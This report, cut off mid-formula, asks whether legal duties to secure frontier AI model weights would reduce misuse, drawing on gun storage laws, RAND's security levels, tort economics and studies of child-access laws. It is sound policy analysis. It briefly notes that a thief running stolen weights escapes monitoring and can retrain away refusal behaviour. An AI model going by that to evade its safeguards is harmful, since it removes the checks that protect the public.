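# Would legal duties to secure dangerous AI model weights reduce misuse? Evidence from gun storage laws and AI security

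## Model weights, their holders and the duty to keep them secure

Model weights are the numbers that a computer adjusts while it trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model. They hold nearly everything the model has learned, and developers store them as files. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run and alter the model. Because the most capable models could help people attack computer systems or make biological weapons, legislators have begun to require the companies that hold the weights to keep others from obtaining them.

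Gun storage laws are the best-studied precedent for a duty to secure model weights. Most US states make gun owners liable in some circumstances when a child gets hold of a gun, and researchers have studied for decades whether such laws prevent deaths. How much of that evidence applies to weights depends on what weights are, who holds them and who wants to steal them.

### What a stolen copy allows

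RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts on security and AI for a study of how to protect model weights. It singles out the weights because they are the end product of expensive training, which takes vast computing power, a great deal of data and accumulated technical improvements. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Someone who steals the weights avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, and the computing power to run it. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent for about 750 words of text.

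A thief who copies a model's weights leaves most of the developer's safeguards behind. A company with a closed-weight model, meaning one whose weights it keeps to itself, usually runs the model on its own servers and sells access over the internet. Customers send text and receive only the model's answers. The company can use separate software to block dangerous requests, keep logs, and close the accounts of people who misuse the service. None of these safeguards are part of the weights, so they don't restrict a thief who runs the model on other machines. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. That training is stored in the weights, so the thief's copy includes it, but further training can undo it. RAND concludes that for someone who has the weights, "abusing the model without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible".

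Hardware requirements somewhat limit who can use stolen weights. The weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) can take up terabytes of storage, and running the model requires specialised chips, bought or rented. Some people who could fire a stolen gun could not meet these requirements, but better-organised ones probably could.

Weights are at least convenient to attach a duty to, because they are files with a location. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with the know-how behind a model, which is scattered across source code, messages and people's memories, and which an employee can give away in a brief conversation. Few people who work with a model need to read its full weights, so a company can have the rest use interfaces that resist copying. The files are also large, which makes an unauthorised transfer easier to spot.

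### Who holds the weights

A holder is any organisation with a usable copy of the weights, most obviously the developer. Cloud companies are also holders when developers train and run models in their data centres, although confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip processes it, can limit what the host sees. Some customers are holders too, because they run a model on their own premises. A deployer is a holder that runs a model for users but did not train it. Someone who only uses a chatbot is not a holder, because they receive the model's answers and not its weights.

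Developers also make multiple copies of the weights internally. RAND says weights need protection in five settings: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet and on-premises installation. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects companies to confine them increasingly to data centres. RAND's list of 38 routes of attack includes extra copies with weaker protection. A duty that bound only the developer would therefore miss some of the copies that a thief might find easiest to reach.

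Open-weight models, which anyone may download, are almost entirely outside the scope of this report. RAND observes that guarding particular copies of a model is pointless once the developer has published it. For these models, the relevant decision is whether to publish.

### Three forms of custodial duty

A custodial duty is a legal duty on a holder to prevent unauthorised access. Lawmakers can set a standard the holder must meet, make the holder liable after harm occurs, or require the holder to report loss, and they often combine these.

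A set standard prescribes precautions in advance, and a holder who neglects them breaks the law even if nothing happens. Giffords, a gun-control organisation whose lawyers track state statutes, describes two such laws. Massachusetts requires any gun that is not under the control of its owner or another authorised user to be kept in a locked container or fitted with a tamper-resistant lock. Since 1 January 2026, California has required owners to use a state-certified safe or device; a first violation costs up to $250, a second up to $500, and a third is a misdemeanour.

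Some laws impose liability only after someone is hurt. Connecticut combines this approach with a storage standard. Owners must lock up their guns, but those who fail to do so are criminally liable only if another person obtains the gun and injures or kills somebody with it. If that person is a minor, is barred from having guns or poses an imminent risk of injury, the owner also owes damages without further proof of fault. Federal law instead rewards owners who secure their handguns. Dealers must supply a locking device with every handgun, and buyers need not use it, but those who do gain immunity from certain lawsuits over a third party's misuse of the gun.

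A duty to report loss requires the holder to tell the authorities, and perhaps others, that the gun or the weights are missing. For guns, some states impose this duty in statutes separate from their storage laws. For weights, its value depends on the holder noticing the theft, which is far from certain.

### The four grades of gun storage law

Child access prevention (CAP) laws are state laws that make a gun owner liable when a minor gets, or could get, an unsecured gun. There is no federal equivalent. In *Preventable tragedies*, Cannon, Reese and colleagues (2023) sorted these laws into four grades according to what has to happen before the owner is liable. They work for the campaign group Everytown, whose state-by-state table, *Which states have secure storage, also known as child access prevention, laws?*, gives more recent numbers for the three stricter grades.

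| When the owner is liable, from weakest to strictest | States in 2021 | States in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The owner knowingly or recklessly gives a child access | 10 | not counted |
| A child gains access to an unsecured gun | 15 | 13 |
| A child is likely to gain access, whether or not one does | 6 | 7 |
| The gun is unlocked at any time when it is out of the owner's control | 2 | 6 |

The largest legal difference is between the weakest grade of law and the rest. The Journalist's Resource's *Do child access prevention laws prevent gun violence?* (2024) explains it as the difference between recklessness and negligence. A reckless owner was aware of the risk, while a negligent owner was not but should have been. Georgia's law is one of the weak ones. It forbids anyone to intentionally, knowingly or recklessly supply a pistol or revolver to a minor, and has no rule on whether or how to lock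 a handgun away. The stricter laws, often called negligent-storage laws, typically apply to an owner who "knows or reasonably should know" that a child could get the gun.

This distinction also explains why published counts of CAP laws differ so much. MacAllister, Miller and Swanson (2025), in *The effect of child access prevention laws on adolescent suicide*, count 35 states and the District of Columbia with some version on 1 January 2025. Giffords and Everytown both now count 26 states, because they leave out most or all of the laws that only punish reckless provision. Giffords' *Gun Law Trendwatch* (2026) lists new storage measures only in Delaware, New York and Virginia. All three already had laws, so the broader total has probably changed little.

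New York has made its gun storage law stricter. It used to require owners to lock their guns mainly if they lived with a minor or with someone barred from having guns. Francesco's Law, named after a 17-year-old who killed himself with an unsecured gun, extends the requirement to any gun outside its owner's immediate possession or control. New York State Senate's *Governor Hochul Signs Bottcher's and Anderson's Nation-Leading Gun Storage Bill, Francesco's Law* (2026) announced the signing on 21 October 2026. *New York expands gun storage rules and ammunition-purchase restrictions* (2026) reported that the rule also covers homes without children. The law would bring the number of states in the strictest grade to seven.

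The grades are less clear-cut than the table suggests. A "child" is anyone under 14 in Iowa and Wisconsin and anyone under 18 in most other states. The two organisations also disagree about some laws. Giffords says Vermont punishes likely access and Maryland punishes only actual access, while Everytown says the reverse. Any study that compares strict states with lax ones depends on how such laws are classified.

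In 16 states and the District of Columbia, according to Giffords' list, child-access prevention (CAP) laws do not hold a gun owner liable if the minor got the gun by entering the premises illegally. CAP laws mostly deal with people who are already in the house, whereas a law on model weights would mainly have to deal with outsiders who break in. The closest equivalent to the child in the house would be a disloyal or careless employee.

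### Security levels for weights

A gun law can require little more than a lock, but adequate protection for model weights depends on who is attacking. RAND therefore defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the type of attacker that a system at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; crude attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
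| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic, moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups; industrial spies; disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | Intelligence agencies; state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The strongest states, when they want one target above others |

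Each level adds measures to the one below. At SL2 the weights are stored only on servers, and the encryption keys are kept in a managed system. SL3 restricts even authorised staff to narrow software interfaces and adds a programme against insider threats. At SL4 the company isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in 2026 to specify requirements for the top level, describes the adversary as having expertise years ahead of anything publicly known.

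RAND offered these lists as benchmarks and said they were not a complete standard or a compliance regime. They rest on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Developers do not publish which level they have reached. The security levels describe how well the weights are protected, whereas the grades of CAP law describe when the law punishes a failure to secure a gun. A legislature could therefore require SL4 and penalise a company only after a theft, or require SL2 and penalise every lapse.

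### From law to misuse

For a custodial duty to reduce misuse, a chain of effects has to hold. The law must change what holders do, the change must prevent some unauthorised access, and the prevented access must have been going to lead to misuse that does not now happen by other means. In the simplest case the effects multiply. Let *c* be the share of careless holders who improve their security because of the law, *p* the share of break-ins that the improvement stops, and *s* the share of thwarted misusers who find a substitute. Misuse that starts with careless holders then falls by

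*c* × *p* × (1 − *s*).

With invented values of one fifth for *c* and one half for each of the other two factors, the reduction is 5 per cent. If any of the three factors is zero, the reduction is zero.

Substitution is a particular concern with AI. Someone who fails to steal a closed-weight model may download an open-weight one, or misuse the closed model through an ordinary account. A capable group may also use distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers to gain some of that model's ability without access to its weights.

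Legislators can attach penalties at any link in the chain from unsecured storage to harm. According to Giffords, Illinois has done so at three links since 1 January 2026. The fine is up to $500 for leaving a gun unsecured where a minor, an at-risk person or someone barred from having guns is likely to get it. The maximum rises to $1,000 if such a person gets the gun, and to $10,000 if that person then injures or kills someone or uses the gun in a crime.

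Most statistical research on CAP laws compares only the laws and the deaths, without examining the steps that connect them. Cannon and colleagues report fewer accidental shootings by children where laws are stricter, while MacAllister and colleagues argue that earlier work overstated the effect on adolescent suicide. Neither result shows which steps worked or failed. Readers need to know that to apply the research to model weights, because guns and weights differ at every step.

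Closed frontier models have few enough holders for a regulator to know them all by name, whereas gun owners are spread over many millions of homes that inspectors will not visit. The first link, from law to conduct, should therefore be considerably stronger for model weights than for guns. But the attacker may be a state rather than a child, and measures that would easily stop a child may do nothing against a state.

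Theft of weights is also harder to notice than theft of a gun, because an intruder can copy the weights and leave the original file unaltered, as SecurityWeek points out. The holder may never learn of it. Police sometimes recover a stolen gun, but nobody can establish that every copy of a stolen file is gone.

How much the holder stands to lose is harder to judge. A careless gun owner risks a child's life and loses the gun if someone steals it. A developer still has its model after a theft but may lose its lead over competitors, and RAND notes that companies have always had this commercial reason to guard their models. But this incentive reflects only the company's own loss, and it is weaker for a cloud host or an on-site customer, since neither paid for the training.

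| | Guns | Closed model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Number of holders | Many millions of households | A small number of developers, plus cloud hosts and on-site customers |
| Strength of the attacker | Usually a child or teenager in the home; sometimes a burglar | Anyone from an amateur to the most capable states, including insiders |
| Copying without removal | Impossible; the owner no longer has the gun | Normal; the original stays in place and the theft may go unnoticed |
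| Recovery after loss | Possible, and it ends the danger from that gun | Practically impossible once copies spread |
| Does the holder suffer from theft? | Yes: loss of the gun, and often danger to the holder's own family | In part: a developer may lose its commercial lead, while most harm from misuse falls on outsiders |

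## Theory: how holder liability is supposed to reduce misuse

Economists who study accidents treat care as spending with diminishing returns. Each lock, staff check or layer of encryption tends to prevent less harm than the one before, and eventually another would cost the holder more than it saves. If the holder is liable for harm to strangers, it has a reason to keep spending after its own losses no longer justify it.

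### The model of care

The legal economist Steven Shavell gave the model its usual form. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, writes *x* for the cost of care and *p*(*x*) for the probability of an accident at that level of care. With *L* for the loss an accident causes, the total cost to society is

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*.

This sum is smallest where 1 + *p*′(*x*)*L* = 0. Here *p*′(*x*) is the change in probability per extra dollar of care, a negative number, so at that point one more dollar of care reduces the expected loss by one dollar. Lawyers call a coarser version the Hand formula, after the American judge Learned Hand, who reasoned in 1947 that an owner is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

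The following numbers are invented. A theft of a developer's weights would cost the developer $100 million in lost business and cost other people $900 million. The developer can choose among four levels of security.

| Security | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of a theft | Total yearly cost to society | Yearly cost to the developer without liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $100m | $10m |
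| Basic | $2m | 5% | $52m | $7m |
| Strong | $12m | 2% | $32m | $14m |
| Extreme | $40m | 1% | $50m | $41m |

Strong security is best for society, but the developer would choose basic security if left alone. Strong security would cost it $10 million a year more than basic and cut the chance of theft by three percentage points. That reduction is worth $30 million to society as a whole but only $3 million to the developer. The developer's own loss also does not grow in proportion to the harm. If the stolen model could do ten times as much damage, the developer might lose no more business.

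If the law made the developer pay the other $900 million, the developer's costs would match society's and it would choose strong security. The case for holder liability rests on this incentive, which exists only if the developer expects to pay.

### Why liability can fail after a theft

Often the developer would not expect to pay damages, because a thief can copy weights without anyone noticing. Even if the theft is discovered, victims of a later attack may be unable to connect the attack to it. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that with open-weight models, victims of a cyberattack would struggle to prove which model the attacker used, whereas a hosted service can keep logs. A thief who runs stolen weights on private machines leaves no such logs either.

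Suppose the developer in the example expects to pay for one theft in ten. A theft then costs it $190 million on average, and upgrading from basic to strong security would save it $5.7 million a year in expected losses, still less than the $10 million the upgrade costs. The developer therefore stays with basic security, as it would without the law. It would switch to strong security only if the chance of having to pay rose above about one in four.

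Liability can discourage a holder from looking for thefts. Ramakrishnan argues that fear of lawsuits deters companies from investigating and disclosing the risks of their products, because the findings become evidence against them. By the same logic, a developer that installs better monitoring may create evidence against itself by discovering a theft that nobody else would have noticed. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, but a court can award those only if somebody else finds out about the harm.

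In principle, higher damages can make up for a low chance of being caught. A developer that pays for only one theft in ten would have the right incentive if it paid $9 billion each time instead of $900 million. But it may not have $9 billion, so Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who are never caught from injurers who cannot pay. Earlier economists had tended to treat them as one group.

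Shavell calls the second group "judgment proof". Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they lose everything either way. He also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

Ramakrishnan applies the idea to AI using the example of a developer worth $5 billion that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 2 to 1 per cent. A $50 million programme cuts it to 0.5 per cent, and a $200 million programme to 0.1 per cent. Society would be far better off with the most expensive programme. But the developer can never lose more than $5 billion, so its expected cost under the basic programme is only $60 million, made up of $10 million for the programme and $50 million in expected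 losses. If it cares only about expected cost, it will not spend $200 million under any liability rule.

Even a solvent holder may escape liability because someone else committed the crime. US courts sometimes treat a criminal's act as breaking the chain of causation between the careless person and the victim. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, makes an exception where the conduct was careless because of the risk of such a crime. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 case in which Florida's supreme court recognised that a holder of anthrax had a duty to guard against a third party stealing it and using it to kill. He thinks courts would often treat negligently stored weights the same way, at least where the harm was severe and highly foreseeable. Courts have not always been as willing to impose liability in gun cases. North Carolina's supreme court held in 2013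 that owning a lawful but dangerous object does not automatically make the owner liable when another person takes it and commits a crime.

Finally, a holder who has never heard of the law will not respond to it. This matters more for guns than for weights, because a frontier developer employs lawyers, while a gun owner may seldom or never think about storage law. A small company that runs a licensed model on its own machines may be more like the gun owner in this respect.

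### What a standard with inspection can fix

A set standard with inspection avoids most of these failures because it applies before any harm occurs. In the invented example, the developer saves $7 million a year by choosing basic security over strong. A yearly inspection with an $8 million fine would outweigh that saving, and the developer could pay the fine even if it could never pay $900 million. Nobody has to detect a theft, trace an attack or argue about the thief's responsibility. Inspection also informs holders who did not know about the duty.

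In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer is likely to escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. For model weights, ability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit both favour regulation. The cost of running the system probably does too, because there are few holders to inspect. Gun storage laws have to be enforced without routine inspection, so an owner who breaks one risks a fine only if someone happens to discover the violation.

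It is difficult to say whether developers or regulators know more about securing model weights. Developers understand their own systems better than a regulator does, and a badly written standard could make them spend heavily on the wrong precautions. But a government may know more than any company about what foreign intelligence agencies can do. A regulator is therefore probably best placed to say which attackers a holder must be able to stop, while the holder is better placed to work out how.

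Regulation and liability can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that neither is enough alone, because the regulator lacks perfect information and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay, so using both is generally better. For AI products, a model by Chen et al. suggests that liability can work well for ordinary losses, but that rules limiting extreme risks can do better at preventing large-scale harm. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but also concludes that frontier AI needs rules that apply before harm occurs. These arguments are theoretical, and Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, describe the effectiveness of legal measures against catastrophic AI harms as uncertain.

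Compulsory insurance could address the judgment-proof problem, but in Shavell's 1986 model it leads holders to take the efficient level of care only if insurers can observe their precautions and set premiums accordingly. Otherwise, a fully insured holder takes no care, because care no longer saves it any money. Insurers of weights would therefore have to inspect security, which would mean doing much of a regulator's job.

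### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a holder pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for harm its activity causes even if it was careful. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024) examines how American tort law could apply to developers whose models cause large-scale harm, including when other people use the models to inflict it. Negligence would mostly govern cases involving stolen weights. The stricter rules of products liability cover products that a company sells or distributes, as Ramakrishnan notes, and a developer does neither when someone steals its model.

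In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil objects that current law requires proof of negligence and severely limits punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss. He proposes strict liability and wider use of punitive damages. In *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It.*, he likens frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. People must already pay for harm from those activities even if they took reasonable precautions. The AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) discusses his idea of letting people sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. That would help with the judgment-proof problem, since courts could make a developer pay for the risk it ran while it still had money. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Legal Priorities Project, a research group,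 recommended strict liability specifically for malicious use of exfiltrated systems.

Under strict liability, someone harmed with stolen weights would not have to show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm, as negligence requires. If a leading intelligence agency robbed a developer whose security could stop only opportunistic criminals, the developer could defend a negligence claim by arguing that the agency would have defeated reasonable security too. Ramakrishnan expects this to matter less in practice, because courts often relax the proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. In a 1998 case he cites, a federal appeals court reasoned that a jury may infer causation when an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens.

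The two also disagree about risks that remain after every reasonable precaution. Weil argues that courts in negligence cases consider only precautions and cannot question the decision to undertake a dangerous activity. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find it negligent to do something that nobody can do safely enough. He is probably right about releasing a plainly dangerous model. But a court is unlikely to find it negligent to let one more customer install the weights. Under strict liability, the holder would have to pay for harm caused by that extra copy even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

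Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability is that AI developers do not capture all the benefits of their models. If they have to pay for every misuse, they may withhold capabilities that do more good than harm. This argument seems less persuasive for storage than for release, because a company can protect the weights better without necessarily making the model less useful to the public, though doing so might slow the company's own research or discourage on-site installations.

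His argument about insolvency is harder to answer. In the invented example, suppose the developer could pay only $200 million of the $900 million owed to others. Under strict liability, basic security costs it $17 million a year in total and strong security costs $18 million, so it stays with basic. Under negligence, strong security frees it from the victims' claims and costs it only $14 million a year, so it chooses strong. Shavell's 1986 paper proves more generally that injurers start taking efficient care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability. But injurers with few enough assets take too little care under both rules. Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer might adopt the $50 million programme if courts accepted that as reasonable care, but it still would not pay for the $200 million one.

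Legislatures can combine the two rules, as Connecticut's gun storage law does. A similar law for weights could impose strict liability only on holders whose security falls below a set level. Holders would know in advance how to avoid liability, and victims would not have to argue about what counts as reasonable care. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different AI harms call for different liability rules, so the rule for stolen weights need not match the rule for a chatbot's bad advice.

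### How much misuse a duty could prevent

Even a well-designed duty affects only misuse that depends on unauthorised access to a holder's copy. The simple three-factor product for misuse that starts with careless holders therefore needs a fourth factor before it can describe misuse as a whole. With new letters, the proportional fall in misuse is

*s* × *c* × *k* × (1 − *r*).

Here *s* is the share of misuse that depends on unauthorised access to a holder's copy, *c* is the share of holders who comply because of the duty, *k* is the share of unauthorised access that compliance stops, and *r* is the share of blocked misusers who find a substitute. The failures of liability described above all reduce *c*. A stronger attacker reduces *k*.

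The result cannot exceed the smallest of the four factors, one of which is (1 − *r*). Invented values illustrate how much this matters.

| Case | *s* | *c* | *k* | *r* | Fall in misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling values | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Every holder complies and every theft fails | 20% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| The same, but substitutes are easy to find | 20% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 2% |
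| A perfect duty with no substitution, but theft is rarely the source | 2% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2% |

In the last two cases, the law has its greatest possible effect on holders, but 98 per cent of the misuse continues. However, the formula counts all misuse equally. If the few incidents that involve stolen weights are the most destructive, *s* should be a share of the harm and could be much larger.

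For accidental shootings by young children, *s* must be close to 100 per cent, since a small child can hardly get a gun except from an adult who failed to secure it. Substitution is also negligible, because a child who causes an accident did not intend the harm and would not seek another way to cause it. Substitution is a greater concern with teenage suicide, because a teenager who cannot get a gun may use another method, and with cyberattacks, because an attacker may have several other models to choose from.

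The factors also depend on one another. If a cloud host and a customer hold the same model, securing the developer's copy may send the thief to one of them instead, so *r* falls as more holders comply. Copying is a more serious complication, because a thief who steals a model's weights can publish the file. Even if nine out of ten attempts fail, all ten would-be users can then have the weights, whereas nine failed gun thefts leave nine people looking elsewhere. For weights, *k* must therefore measure how much misuse the security prevents, which may be far less than the share of break-ins it stops.

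## Comparisons of states before and after gun storage laws

States adopted child access prevention (CAP) laws in different years, and some never adopted one. Researchers can therefore compare the change in deaths in a state that passed a law with the change over the same years in states that did not. Most evidence on whether these laws save lives comes from such comparisons.

### How the comparisons work

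*Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* explains that states with strict gun laws usually have fewer guns as well. Comparing strict states with lax ones at a single moment would therefore mean little, though it would be much easier. In 2020 the firearm suicide rate was 1.8 per 100,000 people in Massachusetts and 20.9 in Wyoming. Suicide by other methods varied far less, from 4.6 in Mississippi to 11.4 in South Dakota. Massachusetts has one of the strictest storage laws in the country, but its residents are also less likely to have a gun at home, so a simple comparison cannot show how much of its low rate is due to the law.

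Following states over time partly solves this problem. In an invented example, a state has 10 gun deaths per million teenagers a year before its law and 8 afterwards, while the rate in states without a law falls from 10 to 9. The first state's rate fell by 20 per cent, but it would presumably have fallen by 10 per cent without the law. The rate ratio is the rate with the law divided by the rate expected without it, here 8/9 or 0.89, so the law's estimated effect is an 11 per cent reduction.

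Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two groups of states would have followed parallel trends if no state had changed its law. That assumption fails if a state that changed its law also expanded mental health care in the same year, or if its legislators passed the law after an unusual run of deaths that would have ended anyway.

Another method, synthetic control, compares each state with a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before the law. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* describes a study by Gius that applied this method to CAP laws in 22 states, using 23 states without related policies for comparison and youth suicide data from 1981 to 2017. Gius found a reduction in youth firearm suicide in nine of the 22 states. This result is hard to interpret because a single state may have few such deaths in a year, so random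 fluctuations can hide a real effect. Researchers also have only 50 states to study, and RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* identifies sparse data as a difficulty for any causal study of state gun laws.

### Estimates since 2020

Terry Schell and other researchers, most of them at RAND, have produced two of the most careful studies. In *Changes in Firearm Mortality Following the Implementation of State Laws* (2020), Schell, Cefalu and colleagues used changes in state law between 1970 and 2016. They estimated a 0.97 probability that a child-access prevention (CAP) law was followed by a lower rate of firearm deaths six years later. They also reported an 11 per cent reduction for three policies together, comparing states that have a CAP law with states that lack one and also have two permissive laws, one on carrying guns and one on using them in self-defence.

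The second study, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024), estimated the effects of ten policies at once on firearm deaths from 1981 to 2019. Its model predicts each state's death rate from the state's rates in the previous two years and from 28 state characteristics, including gun ownership, violent crime and the party in control. The estimated effect of a law is how far the death rate departed from that prediction over the law's first five years. This method does not assume parallel trends. The team chose the model because it had recovered known effects most accurately in simulated data.

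The researchers estimated a rate ratio of 0.94 for all firearm deaths after a CAP law, and a probability of 0.98 that deaths fell. No other single policy in the study had such strong evidence of a reduction. Before looking at the data, they gave each policy equal odds of raising or lowering deaths and a 95 per cent chance of a ratio between 0.82 and 1.22. This cautious assumption pulls weakly supported estimates towards 1. They warn that the probabilities hold only if the model is right. If it omits something that influences both the passing of laws and later deaths, the true effect could be larger or smaller.

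The estimates for suicide and homicide are less stable. RAND's *Firearm Use and Storage Restrictions Associated with Reduction in Firearm Deaths* (2020) described the effect of CAP laws in the first study as generally similar for both. In the second, which included more policies and control variables, the ratio was 0.91 for firearm homicide and 0.98, a smaller reduction, for firearm suicide. A storage law could plausibly reduce homicide, since teenagers sometimes shoot people with a parent's gun and thieves may find fewer guns to steal. But neither figure is secure, because the relative size of the two effects changed when researchers improved the model.

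The overall figure is also surprisingly large for a law about children. Gunshots were killing about 39,000 people a year when the first study appeared, so a 6 per cent reduction nationwide would mean roughly 2,300 fewer deaths a year. Guns killed about 17,000 children between 2009 and 2020, or about 1,400 a year, so even preventing all of those deaths would not produce the estimated reduction. Either CAP laws prevent many adult deaths, or something else was lowering deaths in the states that passed them.

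The newest estimate comes from *State Gun Laws and County-Level Firearm-Related Suicide Rates* (De Sousa Lima Azevedo and Siegel, 2026), which applied difference-in-differences to data from 2000 to 2023 for 637 counties, home to about three quarters of the US population. Child access prevention (CAP) laws were associated with 8.3 per cent fewer firearm suicides among people of all ages. Shaw (2026), in *Firearm Law Combinations Linked to Fewer County Suicides*, reported that five of the eight laws the study examined were independently associated with lower firearm suicide rates.

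The county study's estimate of an 8.3 per cent fall is about four times the 2 per cent that Schell and colleagues estimated for the same outcome. Its margin of error is much narrower, but this may be misleading. All the counties in a state change their law on the same day, so the 637 counties provide far less independent evidence about state laws than their number suggests. Multiplied together, the study's five estimates imply that a state adopting all five laws would cut firearm suicide by about 39 per cent. Schell and colleagues estimated 19 per cent for their most restrictive combination. The two lists of laws differ, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but the gap suggests that the county model may attribute to the laws some of the general difference between states that pass them and states that do not.

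Studies limited to young people better match the purpose of CAP laws. Kivisto, Kivisto and colleagues (2021), in *Adolescent suicide, household firearm ownership, and the effects of child access prevention*, estimated that laws setting storage standards reduced adolescent firearm suicide by 13 per cent. Athey, Nestadt and colleagues (2024), in *A National Evaluation of the Impact of Child Access Prevention Laws*, modelled trends in death rates among people aged 1 to 17 from 1990 to 2020. They also found significantly fewer firearm suicides after storage laws, as well as fewer accidental deaths and homicides. Cannon and colleagues cite several earlier studies that linked CAP laws to fewer accidental shootings of children, including work by Azad and colleagues on children under 15 between 1991 and 2016.

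Athey's team also checked whether young people had switched to other methods or coroners had merely begun to classify the deaths differently, and found no sign of either.

| Study | Outcome | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schell and colleagues, 2024 | All firearm deaths, all ages | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.00 |
| Schell and colleagues, 2024 | Firearm homicide, all ages | 0.91 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
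| Schell and colleagues, 2024 | Firearm suicide, all ages | 0.98 | 0.93 to 1.03 |
| De Sousa Lima Azevedo and Siegel | Firearm suicide, all ages | 0.92 | 0.89 to 0.94 |
| Kivisto and colleagues | Firearm suicide, adolescents | 0.87 | 0.78 to 0.97 |
| Studies in RAND's 2024 review | Firearm suicide, young people | 0.24 to 0.90 | varies by study |

The last row comes from MacAllister and colleagues' summary of the studies behind RAND's review. A ratio of 0.24 would mean that the laws prevent about three quarters of youth firearm suicides, while 0.90 would mean that they prevent a tenth. That difference is large enough to matter when deciding whether a law is worth passing.

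### What RAND's top grade means

RAND has reviewed this research since 2016 and grades the evidence for each effect of each kind of law. The fifth and last scheduled edition of the review, *The Science of Gun Policy*, covers 18 kinds of policy and draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition (RAND, 2026).

*What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that the new edition gives CAP laws the highest grade, "supportive", for reducing firearm suicides, accidental shootings and firearm homicides among children and adolescents. No other policy in the review has such strong and consistent results. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) had already announced the grade for homicide.

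"Supportive" means that several high-quality studies found effects in the same direction. The grades below it are "moderate" and "limited". The grade therefore expresses confidence that there is a reduction, whatever its size, so it can cover studies whose estimates range from 10 to 76 per cent.

The grade also does not show how the laws work. Rosanna Smart, who leads the review, told the radio station KUNC after an earlier edition that CAP laws might lead adults to lock up their guns or discourage some people from buying one, and that RAND had not examined which. This matters for any other custodial duty because, if the laws work by discouraging ownership, they are evidence that making holders liable reduces the number of holders, not that it makes them more careful.

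Several good studies can agree because they share a bias. States that pass child-access prevention laws may differ from other states in ways that nobody has measured, which could bias every study that compares the same 50 states. Having twenty such studies instead of one makes it less likely that their findings are due to chance, but hardly reduces the risk of this bias. MacAllister and colleagues applied the standard check for such differences, which they note was not explicitly used in RAND's 2024 review or the studies in it.

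### The negative-control test

Researchers can check for other causes with a negative control, which is an outcome or group that the law should not affect. Child access prevention (CAP) laws cover only guns, so they should not prevent suicides by hanging or poisoning. They are meant to limit access by minors, so they should have little effect on suicides among adults who have the keys to their own gun safes. If these deaths also fall, something other than the law is probably responsible, and it has probably lowered firearm suicide among adolescents too.

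MacAllister and colleagues chose the study by Kivisto and colleagues because it was the only one in RAND's review with all the numbers they needed. Its ratios were 0.87 for adolescent firearm suicide, 0.91 for adolescent suicide by other methods and 0.94 for firearm suicide among adults. Adolescent suicides by other methods therefore fell by 9 per cent, about two thirds of the 13 per cent fall in the adolescent firearm suicides that the laws were meant to prevent.

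The correction is simple. Suppose a hidden factor multiplies the rate of every kind of suicide by the same amount, *b*. The observed ratio for each outcome is then

observed ratio = true ratio × *b*.

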